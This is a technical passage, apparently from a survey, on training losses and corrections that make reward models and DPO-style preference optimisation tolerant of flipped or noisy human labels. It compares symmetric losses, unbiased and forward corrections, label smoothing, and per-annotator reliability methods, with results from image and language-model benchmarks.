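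The order of the models is unchanged as long as ε is below (k − 1)/k, which is 90% for ten labels. At exactly 90%, all ten labels are equally likely, so the observed label carries no information about the true one.

The main example was mean absolute error, 2 − 2p, where p is the probability the model gives the recorded label. The probabilities of the k possible labels add up to 1, so the losses for those labels add up to 2k − 2. With two labels, p = σ(z), and mean absolute error is twice the sigmoid loss.

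Real flip rates vary between examples. If example x has flip rate ε_x, the two-label proof gives

noisy risk = E[(1 − 2ε_x) · ℓ(z)] + a constant

Training now weights each example by 1 − 2ε_x. In the earlier case where annotators erred on 5% of clear comparisons and 45% of close ones, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. A model that can't fit every label may then fit the close comparisons less well in order to fit the clear ones better.

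The weights don't matter if some model has zero clean risk, because that model's loss is zero on every example and no weighting can make another model better. Without that condition, Ghosh, Manwani and Sastry prove only that the model trained on noisy labels has at most 1/(1 − 2ε_max) times the lowest possible clean risk, where ε_max is the highest flip rate of any example. If ε_max is 40%, the bound is five times the lowest possible clean risk.

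The zero-risk condition is hard to meet. The sigmoid loss never reaches zero, even for a model that gets everything right. If such a model exists, though, multiplying z by a large enough constant restores the tolerance. This brings the sigmoid closer to the 0–1 loss, which makes it flatter and harder to train with.

With more than two labels, tolerating flips that depend on the clean label also requires zero clean risk. For mean absolute error, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry add the condition that, within each class, the correct label is more common than any single wrong one.

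With two labels, these results all require every example's flip rate ε_x to be below ½. If most annotators prefer replies with dead links, ε_x exceeds ½ on those comparisons and the weight 1 − 2ε_x becomes negative. Training then lowers the risk by making the model wrongly prefer the replies with dead links.

### The price of symmetry

If a loss is a convex function of the margin, all its local minima are global, which makes simple models easy to train. But a symmetric loss can be convex only if it is a straight line. If ℓ is convex, then K − ℓ(−z) is concave, and symmetry makes the two equal, so ℓ is both convex and concave. A straight line with a lower bound is flat, so the only useful convex option is the unhinged loss, which has no lower bound. It is unique up to changes of scale and added constants. Lemire Paquin and colleagues prove a matching result for k labels, where the unhinged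 loss is the average score of all the labels minus the score of the recorded one.

If a loss has no lower limit, training can keep reducing it by making the scores larger, so the scores need a cap. If every margin must lie between −B and B, an otherwise unrestricted model trained with the unhinged loss sets each margin to B or −B. Lemire Paquin and colleagues instead divide each set of scores by its overall length before computing the loss.

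The theorem guarantees only that noisy training does as well as clean training with the same loss, so a loss can tolerate noise and still produce a poor model. A linear model trained with the unhinged loss classifies an example only by comparing it with the average positive example and the average negative one. In one of van Rooyen and colleagues' tests on standard datasets, its error rate with clean labels was 19%, compared with 5% for the hinge loss. With 20% of labels flipped, the error rates were 19% for the unhinged loss and 21% for the hinge loss.

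Symmetric losses also do not produce calibrated probabilities. In the earlier group of comparisons, 74% of recorded labels favour reply a. If the model's probability for a is p, the expected mean absolute error is 0.74 · (2 − 2p) + 0.26 · 2p, or 1.48 − 0.96p, which is lowest at p = 1. The model that minimises this loss gives a a probability of 1 whether 74% or 51% of the labels favour it, so its margins do not show how strong a preference is.

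Training with mean absolute error can also be very slow. If the model gives the recorded label probability p, an example's pull on that label's score is 1 − p for log loss and p(1 − p) for half of mean absolute error, which is smaller by a factor of p. An untrained model gives each of k labels a probability of about 1/k, so the initial pull is about half that of log loss with two labels and about a hundredth of it with a hundred labels. Raising the learning rate doesn't fully solve this, because training still favours whatever the model learns first. An example at p = 0.5 pulls about 25 times as hard as one at p = 0.01.

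*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) measured how much more slowly models learn with mean absolute error than with log loss on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in a hundred categories. With clean labels, mean absolute error reached a best accuracy of 38.3% in 2,000 passes through the data, while log loss reached 39.9% after seven. Preference comparisons have only two labels, so reward models trained with mean absolute error avoid most of this slow start.

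### Compromises between log loss and mean absolute error

Zhang and Sabuncu's generalized cross-entropy is

(1 − p^q) / q

where q is a setting between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, the formula approaches −log p, which is log loss, and at q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is half of mean absolute error. Its gradient is the log-loss gradient multiplied by p^q, so an example counts for less when the model finds its label unlikely.

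Zhang and Sabuncu used q = 0.7 in most experiments. At that value, wrong labels supply 45% of the total gradient weight under generalized cross-entropy in the earlier example with margins of 4, compared with 93% under log loss and 20% under the sigmoid loss. Generalized cross-entropy also distorts probabilities less than mean absolute error. For the group in which 74% of labels favour a, a predicted probability of 0.97 minimizes the loss.

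Generalized cross-entropy isn't symmetric, but with two labels and q = 0.7 its two values add up to between 1.10 and 1.43, whereas the sum for log loss has no upper limit. This narrow range limits the damage from uniform flips. At ε = 0.2, the best model under noisy labels has a clean risk at most 0.11 above the minimum. Zhang and Sabuncu also tried a truncated version that is flat when the model gives the label a probability p below 0.5, so training ignores those examples. It needs a warm-up with the ordinary version, because an untrained model gives almost every label a probability below 0.5.

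Symmetric cross-entropy, despite its name, isn't a symmetric loss either. It is a weighted sum of log loss and reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the label and the prediction in the cross-entropy formula:

reverse cross-entropy = −Σ p_j log y_j

Reverse cross-entropy is −Σ_j p_j log y_j, where p_j is the model's probability for label j, and y_j is 1 for the recorded label and 0 for the others. The logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, so in practice a constant −c replaces it. The recorded label contributes nothing, because log 1 = 0, and each other label contributes c · p_j. If p is the model's probability for the recorded label, the other probabilities add up to 1 − p, so the total is c(1 − p), which is mean absolute error multiplied by c/2. (Reverse KL also swaps the two distributions, but it includes the model's entropy as well.) Symmetric cross-entropy keeps a share of ordinary log loss,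 so a recorded label that the model finds very unlikely still strongly affects training.

Normalisation, which divides the loss for the recorded label by the sum of the losses for all labels, makes any positive loss symmetric because the normalised losses always add up to 1. But the normalised loss can then fall just because the denominator grew. Suppose a model gives three labels probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and the first label is correct. Its normalised log loss is 0.28. If the probabilities change to 0.4, 0.599 and 0.001, the loss drops to 0.11, even though the model now gives a wrong label the highest probability.

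Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric Loss Functions for Learning with Noisy Labels*, found that normalised log loss reached only 30.0% accuracy on clean CIFAR-100 labels, compared with 71.3% for ordinary log loss. Adding reverse cross-entropy to the normalised loss raised accuracy to 68.7%. The combined loss is still symmetric because both parts are.

Zhou and colleagues' own proposal relaxes the symmetry condition. They call a loss asymmetric if, whenever one label is more common than every other, the expected loss is lowest when the model gives that label all the probability. A sufficiently flexible model then learns the clean label as long as it is the most common recorded label for each example, even if flip rates vary. Symmetric losses based on the model's probabilities qualify, but so do some others, including

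[(a + 1)^q − (a + p)^q] / q

With a = 0, this is generalized cross-entropy, whose slope with respect to p becomes infinitely steep as p approaches 0. A positive a limits the slope, and a large enough a keeps a rare wrong label from outweighing a common correct one. The a required depends on how much more common the correct label is. With two labels, ε = 0.2 and q = 0.5, an a of 1/15 is enough. Flip rates nearer ½ require a larger a. This also makes the loss behave more like mean absolute error, so the model fits difficult data less well.

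Most of these losses have at least one setting to tune, and its value is the same for every example. Ding, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Improve Noise Tolerance of Robust Loss via Noise-Awareness*, point out that a setting strong enough to suppress wrong labels also weakens the influence of correct ones. They train a small second network to choose the setting for each example.

### What happened on image and text datasets

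In Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry's experiments, the dataset closest to preference data was IMDb, a set of film reviews with two labels. With clean labels, log loss and mean absolute error both reached 88.1% accuracy. With 30% of the labels flipped at random, accuracy fell to 64.7% for log loss and 73.5% for mean absolute error. The drop of almost 15 points for mean absolute error is consistent with the theorem, which doesn't cover finite data or imperfect training.

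A 2026 comparison by Lemire Paquin and colleagues covers most of the losses in this section. They trained image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and measured accuracy on clean test labels. In the uniform condition, they replaced 40% of training labels with random other labels. In the class-dependent condition, they changed labels to a particular wrong category with 40% probability, such as "truck" to "automobile" in CIFAR-10. α-MAE is their own weighted combination of the unhinged loss and mean absolute error.

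| Loss | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, uniform | CIFAR-10, class-dependent | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, uniform | CIFAR-100, class-dependent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 93.5% | 69.7% | 75.4% | 77.3% | 47.8% | 45.5% |
| Mean absolute error | 88.8% | 84.3% | 58.7% | 16.7% | 7.3% | 5.6% |
| Generalized cross-entropy | 93.5% | 74.3% | 75.3% | 61.4% | 56.4% | 40.2% |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 93.0% | 87.9% | 76.3% | 76.4% | 48.4% | 44.9% |
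| Normalised log loss + reverse cross-entropy | 90.9% | 86.0% | 77.8% | 68.2% | 58.0% | 42.5% |
| Normalised log loss + asymmetric loss | 91.1% | 86.2% | 78.6% | 68.6% | 59.7% | 44.9% |
| Unhinged | 93.0% | 86.2% | 76.6% | 74.7% | 59.9% | 42.6% |
| α-MAE | 92.6% | 88.2% | 77.0% | 74.0% | 65.9% | 42.0% |

The best tolerant losses beat log loss by about 18 points on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 under uniform noise, but under class-dependent noise they gain about three points on CIFAR-10 and nothing on CIFAR-100. Zhou and colleagues got similar results. On CIFAR-10 with 40% class-dependent noise, their asymmetric losses used alone scored 56–61%, compared with 74.7% for log loss. The correct label was still the most common one in every category, so in theory the losses should have tolerated this noise, but the networks underfitted.

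The 18-point gain also depends on how long training lasts. Zhang and Sabuncu used the network from the epoch with the best accuracy on held-out noisy labels. With 40% uniform noise on CIFAR-10, log loss then reached 81.9% accuracy and generalized cross-entropy 87.1%. The networks differ between the two papers, so the comparison is rough, but early stopping seems to provide much of the benefit of a tolerant loss. Generalized cross-entropy may also need early stopping. When Zhang and Sabuncu used it to train a shallower network for 100 epochs with 40% wrong labels, accuracy finished at 64.8%, compared with 79.1% for the truncated version of the loss.

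The learning-rate schedule can matter even more than the loss. The table's results come from training with a learning rate that declined smoothly throughout. When Lemire Paquin and colleagues kept the rate constant until the last 5% of training, accuracy on CIFAR-100 with class-dependent noise rose from 42.6% to 64.8% for the unhinged loss, but only from 45.5% to 49.1% for log loss. The change in schedule took the unhinged loss from slightly worse than log loss to almost 16 points better.

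### Errors made by people

Results from artificial noise may not hold for human mistakes. *Hard Samples, Bad Labels* (2025) tests losses against realistic errors using CIFAR-10N, the human re-labelling of CIFAR-10 described earlier, and a CIFAR-100 counterpart. Lemire Paquin and colleagues also tested their losses on both datasets. The table compares accuracy on three versions of CIFAR-10N with their uniform-noise results.

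| Loss | Vote among three people (9% wrong) | One person (17–18% wrong) | Wrong label if any of the three gave one (40% wrong) | Uniform noise (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised log loss + reverse cross-entropy | 89.2% | 87.7% | 79.7% | 86.0% |
| Normalised log loss + asymmetric loss | 89.3% | 87.7% | 79.9% | 86.2% |
| Unhinged | 90.3% | 88.3% | 77.2% | 86.2% |
| α-MAE | 90.7% | 89.5% | 81.3% | 88.2% |

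At an error rate of 40%, human errors lower accuracy with these losses by six to nine points more than uniform noise does. The results are closer to those for class-dependent noise, which makes sense because people confuse automobiles with trucks far more often than with frogs. The 40% version is noisier than ordinary annotation because, by design, it keeps mistakes that a vote would remove. With one person's labels, the choice among these four losses changes accuracy by less than two points. The comparison leaves out log loss, the standard choice, so it doesn't show how much any of the four improves on it.

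Lemire Paquin and colleagues included log loss in a test on WebVision, a large collection of web images with unreliable labels. Log loss reached 61.2%, generalized cross-entropy 59.4% and symmetric cross-entropy 68.0%. The best result, 74.0%, came from generalized cross-entropy made symmetric by subtracting its average over all labels. A tolerant loss can therefore help a lot with naturally occurring errors, but the theory for uniform flips doesn't predict which one will.

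## Can the loss be corrected if the error rate is known or can be estimated?

Symmetric losses tolerate random flips whatever the flip rate is, but the models they produce don't show how strong a preference is. Someone who knows the flip rate can instead keep log loss and adjust it so that the errors cancel out. This recovers both the ranking and the strength of each preference that error-free labels would have given. In practice people have to estimate the rate, and some corrections fail badly when the estimate is even slightly too high.

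### Cancelling the errors on average

Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, look for a replacement loss, ℓ̃, whose average over the random flips equals the clean loss. Let z be the margin for the clean label. The recorded label matches the clean one with probability 1 − ε, so the replacement must satisfy

(1 − ε) · ℓ̃(z) + ε · ℓ̃(−z) = ℓ(z)

The same must hold if the other reply is the better one, which swaps z and −z:

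(1 − ε) · ℓ̃(−z) + ε · ℓ̃(z) = ℓ(−z)

Multiplying the upper equation by 1 − ε and the lower one by ε, then subtracting, removes ℓ̃(−z) and leaves

ℓ̃(z) = [(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) − ε · ℓ(−z)] / (1 − 2ε)

*Provably Robust DPO* applies this formula, the unbiased correction, to preference data. It computes the margin from DPO's implicit rewards, and the resulting method is called robust DPO. The formula also works with a separate reward model, and with the hinge and squared losses of SLiC and IPO.

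For log loss, ℓ(−z) = ℓ(z) + z, so the correction simplifies to

ℓ̃(z) = ℓ(z) − εz / (1 − 2ε)

The extra term adds ε/(1 − 2ε) to the gradient weight of every label, right or wrong. For example, when ε = 0.2 and the clean label has a margin of 4 in a group of comparisons, log loss gives correct labels a weight of 0.018, which raises the margin, and flipped labels a weight of 0.98, which lowers it. Since 20% of the labels are flipped, the net weight is 0.18 downwards, so the noise pushes the margin back towards zero. The correction adds 0.33 to both weights. Correct labels then contribute 0.8 × 0.35 upwards and flipped ones 0.2 × 1.32 downwards. The net weight is 0.018 upwards, exactly what clean labels would produce.

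A symmetric loss gains nothing from this. Since ℓ(−z) = K − ℓ(z), the formula only rescales the loss and adds a constant.

Natarajan and colleagues also cover flip rates that depend on the clean label. Suppose an annotator picks the left reply in 30% of cases where the right one is better, and the right reply in 10% of cases where the left one is better. If z is the margin for the clicked reply, the corrected loss is [0.7 · ℓ(z) − 0.1 · ℓ(−z)] / 0.6 for a click on the left and [0.9 · ℓ(z) − 0.3 · ℓ(−z)] / 0.6 for a click on the right. At a margin of zero, the gradient for a click on the right is 1.5 times as large as for a click on the left, which makes sense because this annotator's clicks on the right are more trustworthy.

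### Variance and runaway margins

At a flip rate of 40%, the correction becomes 3ℓ(z) − 2ℓ(−z). With log loss and a clean margin of 4, a correct label has a loss of −7.98 and a flipped one has a loss of 12.02. The average, 0.6 × (−7.98) + 0.4 × 12.02, is 0.018, the same as the clean loss, but the individual values are hundreds of times larger. The standard deviation is

|z| · √(ε(1 − ε)) / (1 − 2ε)

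At z = 4, the corrected loss on a single comparison has a standard deviation of 1.5 for a flip rate of 10%, 2.7 for 20% and 9.8 for 40%. At the 40% rate, even an average over 10,000 comparisons would typically be off by about 0.1, more than five times the loss it estimates.

*Provably Robust DPO* proves that enough data overcomes this variance. The trained policy's shortfall in true reward is at most proportional to √(d/n) / (1 − 2ε), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Robust DPO therefore needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many comparisons as DPO needs with clean labels, the same factor as for symmetric losses. The proof assumes that the policy's parameters are bounded, that its scores are weighted sums of fixed features, and that the starting model's replies vary in all of those features. In an experiment on writing positive film reviews, robust DPO was trained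 on 10,000 comparisons with 40% of the labels reversed. It reached an average reward of 0.99, the same as DPO with clean labels. The dataset left out pairs of very similar quality.

The limit on the parameters matters because the corrected log loss has no lower bound. At ε = 0.4, a label with a margin of 10 has a loss of −20, and one with a margin of 100 has a loss of −200. A network that can set each margin separately can lower its average loss without limit by raising the margin in favour of every recorded label, including the wrong ones. Ordinary log loss also falls as these margins grow, but by less and less. Natarajan and colleagues state their basic result for bounded losses, and log loss is unbounded.

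The errors cancel only when many labels share a margin. If a share q of the labels in a group favour reply a, the corrected loss is lowest where

σ(z) = (q − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

In the earlier group, with q = 0.74 and ε = 0.2, the formula gives 0.9, the clean probability. But once q reaches 0.8, it gives 1 or more, and no finite margin is best. If the group had only ten labels, eight or more of them would favour a about half the time. With a single label per comparison, as in most preference datasets, q is always 0 or 1. The correction then depends on the model generalising across comparisons, and on short training or limits on the weights to stop the margins from growing.

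### Label smoothing and conservative DPO

Label smoothing starts from the same idea, that a recorded label has probability ε of being wrong, but it adds the opposite label's loss instead of subtracting it:

(1 − ε) · ℓ(z) + ε · ℓ(−z)

*Provably Robust DPO* credits the preference version, conservative DPO, to a 2023 note by Eric Mitchell. For log loss, the formula equals ℓ(z) + εz. The εz term penalises large margins, whereas the unbiased correction rewards them.

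A label's gradient weight is now σ(−z) − ε. It reaches zero at

z = ln((1 − ε) / ε)

which is 2.2 for ε = 0.1 and 1.4 for ε = 0.2. Beyond that margin the weight is negative, and training pulls the margin back down. A network can still memorise a wrong label, but it has no reason to become more than 90% sure of one when ε = 0.1. In DPO this allows plenty of movement, because with β = 0.1 a margin of 2.2 means that the odds of the chosen reply have grown by a factor of e^22.

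Smoothing doesn't undo the effect of random flips. The flips shrink the learned margins, and smoothing shrinks them further. In the group where 74% of recorded labels favour a, the clean margin is 2.20. Log loss gives a margin of 1.05, and smoothing with ε = 0.2 lowers it to 0.59. Conservative DPO is therefore best understood as protection against overconfidence.

### Forward correction

Another approach leaves the loss alone and corrects the prediction. The model estimates the probability that a faultless supervisor would choose the reply, σ(z), and a formula converts this into the probability that a fallible one would:

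−log((1 − ε) · σ(z) + ε · σ(−z))

The forward correction adds the label noise to the model's prediction and fits the result to the noisy label frequencies, so σ(z) itself ends up at the clean probability. *Provably Robust DPO* shows that the loss in conservative DPO, which smooths the labels, is never smaller than the forward-corrected loss. Smoothing is therefore a cautious approximation to the forward correction.

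The table compares the losses at ε = 0.2. The last column gives the best margin for the group in which 74% of the recorded labels favour a.

| Loss | Weight at z = 4 | Weight at z = 0 | Weight at z = −4 | Best margin for the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.018 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.05 |
| Unbiased correction | 0.35 | 0.83 | 1.32 | 2.20 |
| Label smoothing | −0.18 | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Forward correction | 0.013 | 0.30 | 0.050 | 2.20 |

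The unbiased and forward corrections give the same ratio of weights for any pair of opposite margins. In both, a label at −4 has about 3.7 times the weight of one at 4. But the forward correction's weights all shrink towards zero as margins grow in either direction, so it is a redescending loss. Its value stays between 0.22 and 1.61 at this flip rate, so no single label can drive it to minus infinity.

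Like other redescending losses, it isn't convex, and it makes a confidently wrong model learn slowly from a correct label. At a margin of −8, a label has about a thousandth of the weight it would have under log loss.

Reward models have used this correction since before chatbots. Christiano and colleagues, in *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), trained agents on Atari games and simulated robots by asking people to compare short video clips. They assumed a 10% chance that the person answered at random, on the grounds that people keep making some mistakes however different the clips are. A random answer is right half the time, so the predicted probability of the recorded choice is

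0.9 · σ(z) + 0.1 · ½ = 0.95 · σ(z) + 0.05 · σ(−z)

which is a forward correction with ε = 0.05. The gradient weight peaks at 0.63 near a margin of −1.5, then falls to 0.24 at −4 and 0.006 at −8. Under log loss it would keep rising towards 1.

### Using one rate for the whole dataset

The simplest way to estimate ε is to try several values and keep the one that works best on held-out data. Natarajan and colleagues tuned their rates by cross-validation, and their methods reached over 88% accuracy on a synthetic dataset with 40% of the labels corrupted. *Provably Robust DPO* tried rates of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on Anthropic's HH data and found that 10% gave the best agreement with held-out choices. As with early stopping, this picks the most accurate model if flips are uniform, but the rate used to train that model may not be the true error rate.

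The best value, 10%, is lower than the 15–30% error rate inferred from annotator agreement. One reason may be that many human errors happen on close calls. The Bradley–Terry model already accounts for those, so ε should cover only mistakes that remain likely when one reply is clearly better, such as misclicks and misread questions. Audit estimates have the same problem. If a careful reviewer re-labels 400 randomly chosen comparisons and reverses 80 of them, the total error rate is 20%, give or take four points. Using that figure as ε would count errors on close calls twice. A better estimate would be the reversal rate among comparisons the reviewer finds obvious.

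Overestimating the rate does more damage than underestimating it. In the group with a clean probability of 0.9 and a true flip rate of 20%, the unbiased and forward corrections both lead to these probabilities:

| Assumed flip rate | Probability the model learns |
|---|---|
| 0% (plain log loss) | 0.74 |
| 10% | 0.80 |
| 20% | 0.90 |
| 25% | 0.98 |
| 26% or more | no finite margin is best |

When a comparison is clearer, a smaller overestimate of the error rate is enough to cause trouble. If the clean probability is 0.99, the limit is 20.6%, so overestimating by one percentage point drives the margin towards infinity. Under the forward correction, the gradient shrinks as the margin grows, but under the unbiased correction with an assumed rate of 30%, each label's weight never drops below 0.75, so the margin keeps growing throughout training. Conservative DPO doesn't have this problem, because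 a higher ε only makes its margins smaller.

### Estimating each annotator's reliability

Using a single error rate ignores the difference between careful and careless annotators. *RE-PO* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) estimates a reliability η for each annotator, the probability that the annotator's label is right. It uses expectation-maximisation, a method for fitting a model when some variables are hidden, in this case whether each label is correct.

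Every annotator starts with η = 0.9. For each label in a batch, the method calculates the probability w that the label is correct, given the annotator's reliability and the model's current margin:

w = η · σ(z) / [η · σ(z) + (1 − η) · σ(−z)]

With η = 0.9, w is 0.998 at a margin of 4, 0.9 at zero and 0.14 at −4. The model takes a training step on w · ℓ(z) + (1 − w) · ℓ(−z), which is label smoothing with a separate rate for each label. Each annotator's η then moves a tenth of the way towards the average w of their labels in the batch, and the cycle repeats with the next batch.

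The gradient weight in that training step is w − σ(z), which is 0.12 at a margin of −4. The forward correction with ε = 0.1 gives the same weight at every margin, so RE-PO is a forward correction that learns its flip rates during training. Cao and colleagues write that a very low w reverses the direction of training. That can't happen in their batch-by-batch algorithm while η is above ½, because w is then always greater than σ(z), so a suspect label still moves the model in the label's recorded direction, but very weakly.

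One label with a low w came from a task that asked for only a topic number. The rejected reply gave the right number and a short explanation. The chosen reply gave the same number, then invented and answered a long series of further problems, some of them wrongly. The method estimated the probability that this label was correct at about 4%.

Cao and colleagues tested RE-PO on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a system's answers with reference answers. They used two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, and four training methods, including DPO and IPO. RE-PO raised the length-adjusted win rate in all eight combinations, by 1.3 to 7.0 percentage points. With DPO, the rate rose from 28.5% to 35.5% on one model and from 40.8% to 44.1% on the other. Plain label smoothing did better than RE-PO in two of the eight combinations.

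Those datasets don't record who supplied each label, so the method could estimate only one shared reliability. MultiPref records this, and when the method estimated a separate reliability for each of the dataset's 227 annotators, its win rates were 3.0 and 4.4 points higher than DPO's. Cao and colleagues didn't compare this with a single shared reliability on the same data, so it is unclear how much the separate estimates helped.

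In a test that took GPT-4o's labels as the truth and added known amounts of random noise, the estimated reliabilities closely followed the real ones. Cao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true values from any starting point, provided that the model already predicts clean preferences perfectly and the annotator's comparisons aren't all random guesses. The first condition is demanding, since a model that already predicted clean preferences perfectly would hardly need the labels.

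In practice, the starting value of η matters. Starting at 0.9 gave the 35.5% win rate, while starting at 0.55, 0.75 or 0.99 gave 31.4%, 31.1% and 30.9%. These are still better than DPO, but by less than half as much.

A biased model is a bigger problem than a poor starting value. Suppose a model wrongly favours replies with dead links. A careful annotator disagrees with it in 30% of comparisons, each at a margin of −4, and agrees with it in the rest, each at a margin of 4. If the model is not updated, the annotator's estimated reliability settles at 71%, even if all the labels are right. An annotator who shares the model's bias and always agrees with it gets an estimate near 100%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could make the method trust the wrong labels.

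When several people label the same pair, their votes can be used to estimate how reliable the label is. Huang and colleagues do this in their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, which gives pairs with a strong consensus more influence on training. The method doesn't rely on the model's own predictions at the start, but it can't detect a mistake that most annotators share.

### Treating each pair as clean, flipped or tied

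If two replies are equally good, neither the recorded label nor its reverse is right. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, therefore add a third possibility. For each pair, their method computes DPO's margin z and standardises it by subtracting a running average and dividing by a running standard deviation. Call the result u. It then gives the pair three scores:

- clean: log π_clean + u/τ
- flipped: log π_flip − u/τ
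- tied: log π_tie − |u|/τ_tie

The π values are fixed starting weights for the three cases, and τ and τ_tie set how quickly the scores change with u. A softmax exponentiates the scores and divides each result by their total, giving weights that add up to 1. The training loss combines ℓ(z) for the clean case, ℓ(−z) for the flipped case, and, for the tied case, log(1 + e^|z|), which is smallest at a margin of zero.

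The margins carry little information early in training, so the method starts with ordinary DPO and phases in the correction later. Even then, it mixes the corrected loss with the DPO loss, relying more on the correction when one of the pair's three weights is clearly the largest. If all three weights are equal, it uses only the DPO loss for that pair.

Cho and colleagues compared PLC-DPO with other methods across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, using language models as judges. Answers from models trained with PLC-DPO beat those from a DPO-trained model 60.5% of the time on average, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method. The win rate varied by benchmark, and with a 1.5-billion-parameter model it was 66.9% on one and 42.5% on another. The results also depended on the judge. On AlpacaEval 2, with a 7-billion-parameter model, PLC-DPO led the strongest competitor by 2.4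 points in the main results but by a quarter of a point when Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the judge.

RE-PO did much worse in this comparison than in its own paper. With the same 7-billion-parameter model, it scored lower than plain DPO on six of seven benchmarks. Cho and colleagues started from models that had only been trained to imitate example conversations, while Cao and colleagues started from finished chat models. A weaker starting model could make RE-PO's early estimates less reliable, but RE-PO did better with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, so this can't be the whole explanation.

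Standardising the margin has its own risk, because the evidence for a flip then depends on how a pair compares with others. If the running average is 1.5 and the standard deviation is 1, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has u = −1, which counts as evidence of a flip even though the model agrees with the recorded label. Some pairs always fall below the average, even in a dataset with no mistakes, so the result depends heavily on the starting weights and on the blending with DPO.

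With the flipped case, the method can also train against a correct label, which RE-PO avoids as long as η is above ½. If the warm-up has trained the model to favor dead links, a careful annotator's labels will have unusually low margins, and the method will tend to reverse them. Cho and colleagues checked for this kind of self-confirmation and report that the three-way sorting was stable.

### Calibrating with a small clean set

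Noisy labels alone generally aren't enough to estimate how the error rate varies from one example to the next, so *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) adds a few labels that experts have checked. The method handles feedback on single replies, such as likes and dislikes. It lets each reply x have its own error rates, where μ(x) is the chance that a good reply gets a dislike and ν(x) is the chance that a bad reply gets a like.

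A small network guesses both rates from the question and the reply. The method then uses them to convert each recorded label r, which is 1 for a like and 0 for a dislike, into an estimate of the clean one:

(r − ν) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, a like becomes 1.17 and a dislike becomes −0.5. Neither is a possible label, but on average they equal the true label exactly. Good replies get 90% likes and average 1, while bad replies get 30% likes and average 0.

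The method checks the guessed rates by comparing the converted labels with the clean set. It uses optimal transport, which matches one collection of items to another so that the total difference between matched items is as small as possible. Two examples count as more different if their labels differ or if their texts have different meanings. Training adjusts the network to reduce the total difference, so the converted labels come to resemble the clean labels of similar replies. The reward model then trains with Natarajan and colleagues' unbiased correction, using the estimated μ(x) and ν(x) for each reply.

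Pan and colleagues prove that this correction recovers the clean risk on average if the estimated rates are correct. In their experiments, it outperformed other noise-correction methods and led to better policies after reinforcement learning. In *When Human Preferences Flip*, Xu, Ye and colleagues propose a version of DPO for pairwise comparisons that also lets the flip rate vary from pair to pair.

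Errors in the estimated rates do the most harm where the estimates are high, because the correction divides by 1 − μ − ν. This doubles the loss if the two rates add up to 0.5 and multiplies it by ten if they add up to 0.9. An overestimate can therefore give a few replies a large share of the influence on training, even though their labels are estimated to be the least reliable.

The clean set also has to include the kinds of replies that annotators misjudge. If experts have checked no replies with dead links, the matching step has to compare such replies with others on similar subjects whose links work. If the experts liked most of those working-link replies, the network has no basis for correcting the likes that annotators gave to replies with dead links. A few hundred checked labels may be enough to estimate an average error rate, but a random sample of that size can easily miss an uncommon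 kind of mistake. A mistake that affects 0.5% of replies would appear about once in 200 checked labels.

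## Which losses hold up when preference labels are flipped?

When researchers flip preference labels at random, the sigmoid loss and its close relatives usually lose less accuracy than log loss, while the hinge and squared losses do about as badly as log loss. The sigmoid loss and its relatives have a large advantage in small networks that see the same comparisons many times. In language models, the advantage is typically two to six percentage points at high flip rates, and part of it is present even when researchers flip no labels.

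### One-sided mistakes

If an annotator prefers the left of two replies, swapping their order changes the label from "left" to "right" without changing its meaning. Most labels lack this useful property. A reward model treats both versions of the comparison alike because its margin is one reply's score minus the other's.

Nishimori and colleagues use this property to simplify mistakes that favour one side. Suppose the left reply is better in a share π of comparisons, and annotators flip a share ε_L of those labels and a share ε_R of the others. By their lemma, the noisy risk is the same as under uniform flips at the rate

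π · ε_L + (1 − π) · ε_R

The earlier annotator wrongly picks the left reply 30% of the time and the right reply 10% of the time. If the better reply is on the left in half the comparisons, these errors are equivalent to a uniform flip rate of 20%. A symmetric loss then tolerates the annotator's bias toward the left without separate corrections for left and right choices.

This works only if a reply's position is independent of its content. Shuffling the replies before annotators see them ensures this independence. It doesn't help to shuffle them afterwards, because the loss doesn't depend on their order.

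Nishimori and colleagues themselves give an example that breaks this condition: an annotator who always prefers GPT-4's reply to GPT-3.5's, whatever the quality. If GPT-4's reply is better 80% of the time, only 20% of the labels are wrong, but the flip rate is 100% on the comparisons that GPT-3.5 should have won. A model that can recognise GPT-4's style will learn to prefer it under any of these losses. Nishimori and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes flips are unrelated to content.

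### How the preference losses treat disputed labels

With IPO's squared loss, the gradient from a label grows without limit as the model more strongly favors the rejected response. SLiC's hinge loss caps the gradient at 1, but the gradient is zero for any label with a margin above 1. Once the model has learned the common pattern, correct labels may therefore contribute nothing to training while mistaken labels keep their full weight.

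SymPO, from Nishimori and colleagues, puts DPO's implicit rewards into a symmetric loss, either the sigmoid or the ramp. *ROPO* (2024) uses a weighted mixture of log loss and the sigmoid loss. The log-loss part keeps moving the model toward a label even when the model gives that label a very low probability, so the mixture reduces the influence of mistaken labels without removing it.

Dr. DPO, the method in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024), needs one extra line of code. DPO averages the losses in a batch, whereas Dr. DPO minimises

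−β′ · log E[σ(z)^(1/β′)]

where E is the average over the batch and β′ is a setting. Differentiating this gives each label the weight

σ(−z) · σ(z)^(1/β′) / E[σ(z)^(1/β′)]

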